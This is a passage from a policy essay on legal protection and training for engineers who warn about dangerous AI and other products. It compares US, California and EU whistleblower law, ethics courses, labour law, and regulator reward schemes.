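The proposed federal standard would most help people who foresee a danger. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned the government about OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person, because the warning would have been about a risk, not a crime. California's law probably would not have applied, since a break-in at another company's servers is unlikely to reach its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in costs.

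European law is better for employees in one important respect, because once they show that they reported a breach and were then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. This matters because companies almost always give another reason, and employees rarely have the documents to refute it. The EU's AI Office also opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the directive covers breaches of law, so a European engineer who fears a danger that no law addresses may still be unprotected.

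None of these laws would clearly have protected the three OpenAI researchers, because whistleblower laws generally protect people who report a problem to an authority, and METR and Redwood Research are not government bodies. Much AI safety work depends on ordinary technical conversations with outside experts, and a company can forbid these or punish employees for having them. A law could protect such conversations by giving certain independent evaluators official status, so that talking to them counted as a report.

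### Training and structural reform together

In *It's Always Both* (2023), the philosophers Alex Madva, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly replied to Chater and Loewenstein, who had argued that policies aimed at individuals draw attention away from reforming the system. The philosophers think changing individuals or changing systems is a false choice, because laws and institutions change only when people vote, organise or use their positions to change them, and individuals find it hard to change for long in a system that works against them. An ethics course could therefore be worthwhile if it led engineers to change how their company makes decisions, even if it did not improve their own designs.

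A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a company plans 100 harmful features a year, employees object to 20% of them, and managers drop 20% of those, or four features. Doubling either percentage would stop eight features, and doubling both would stop 16.

However, even if the two remedies depend on each other, they may not deserve equal effort. If most employees already object and managers ignore nearly all of them, protecting objectors will stop far more harmful features than teaching the rest to object. The surveys of developers suggest that many companies are like this, but they cannot prove it.

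Widder and colleagues want ethics teaching to include how to build collective power. This would bring unfamiliar material, such as labour law, into computing courses. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is less clear that it protects protests about what a product does to strangers, and the law does not cover most managers. Someone considering a sit-in would benefit from knowing this beforehand.

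Cech and Finelli's course, which prepares engineers to be watchdogs for the public, covers some of the same material. A graduate who knows how to document a concern and which agency to call has a better chance of getting it addressed than one who only knows that something is wrong, though how much better depends on whether the agency has any power over the company. Universities can teach this material within a year or two, while legislation often takes much longer, which is a practical reason to start with the course.

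### Whose risk it should be

One objection to relying on employees to challenge harmful products is that it asks them to do a regulator's job. A safety inspector is paid to enter a factory and demand records, while an engineer who does something similar may lose a career, a visa or a large amount of stock. Employees with savings or a rare skill can most easily take that risk, so how well a society learns about dangerous products would depend partly on whether the employees who know about them have either.

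The objection is particularly strong in AI, where outsiders have few other sources of information. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the OpenAI firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026). Regulators could take over much of the burden by inspecting companies, requiring them to report incidents, and appointing outside evaluators whom the companies cannot dismiss.

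Regulators would still need help from people inside companies. Volkswagen's staff deceived well-equipped regulators for over a year, until one employee told them the truth. Inspectors can demand only the records that someone has kept, and they have to know what to look for.

Regulators can reduce the financial risk of speaking up. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A similar scheme for AI would attract some people who mainly want the money, and investigators would have to spend time checking some false or exaggerated reports. But engineers with families and no savings could then consider reporting dangers that today only colleagues with a private income can afford to report.
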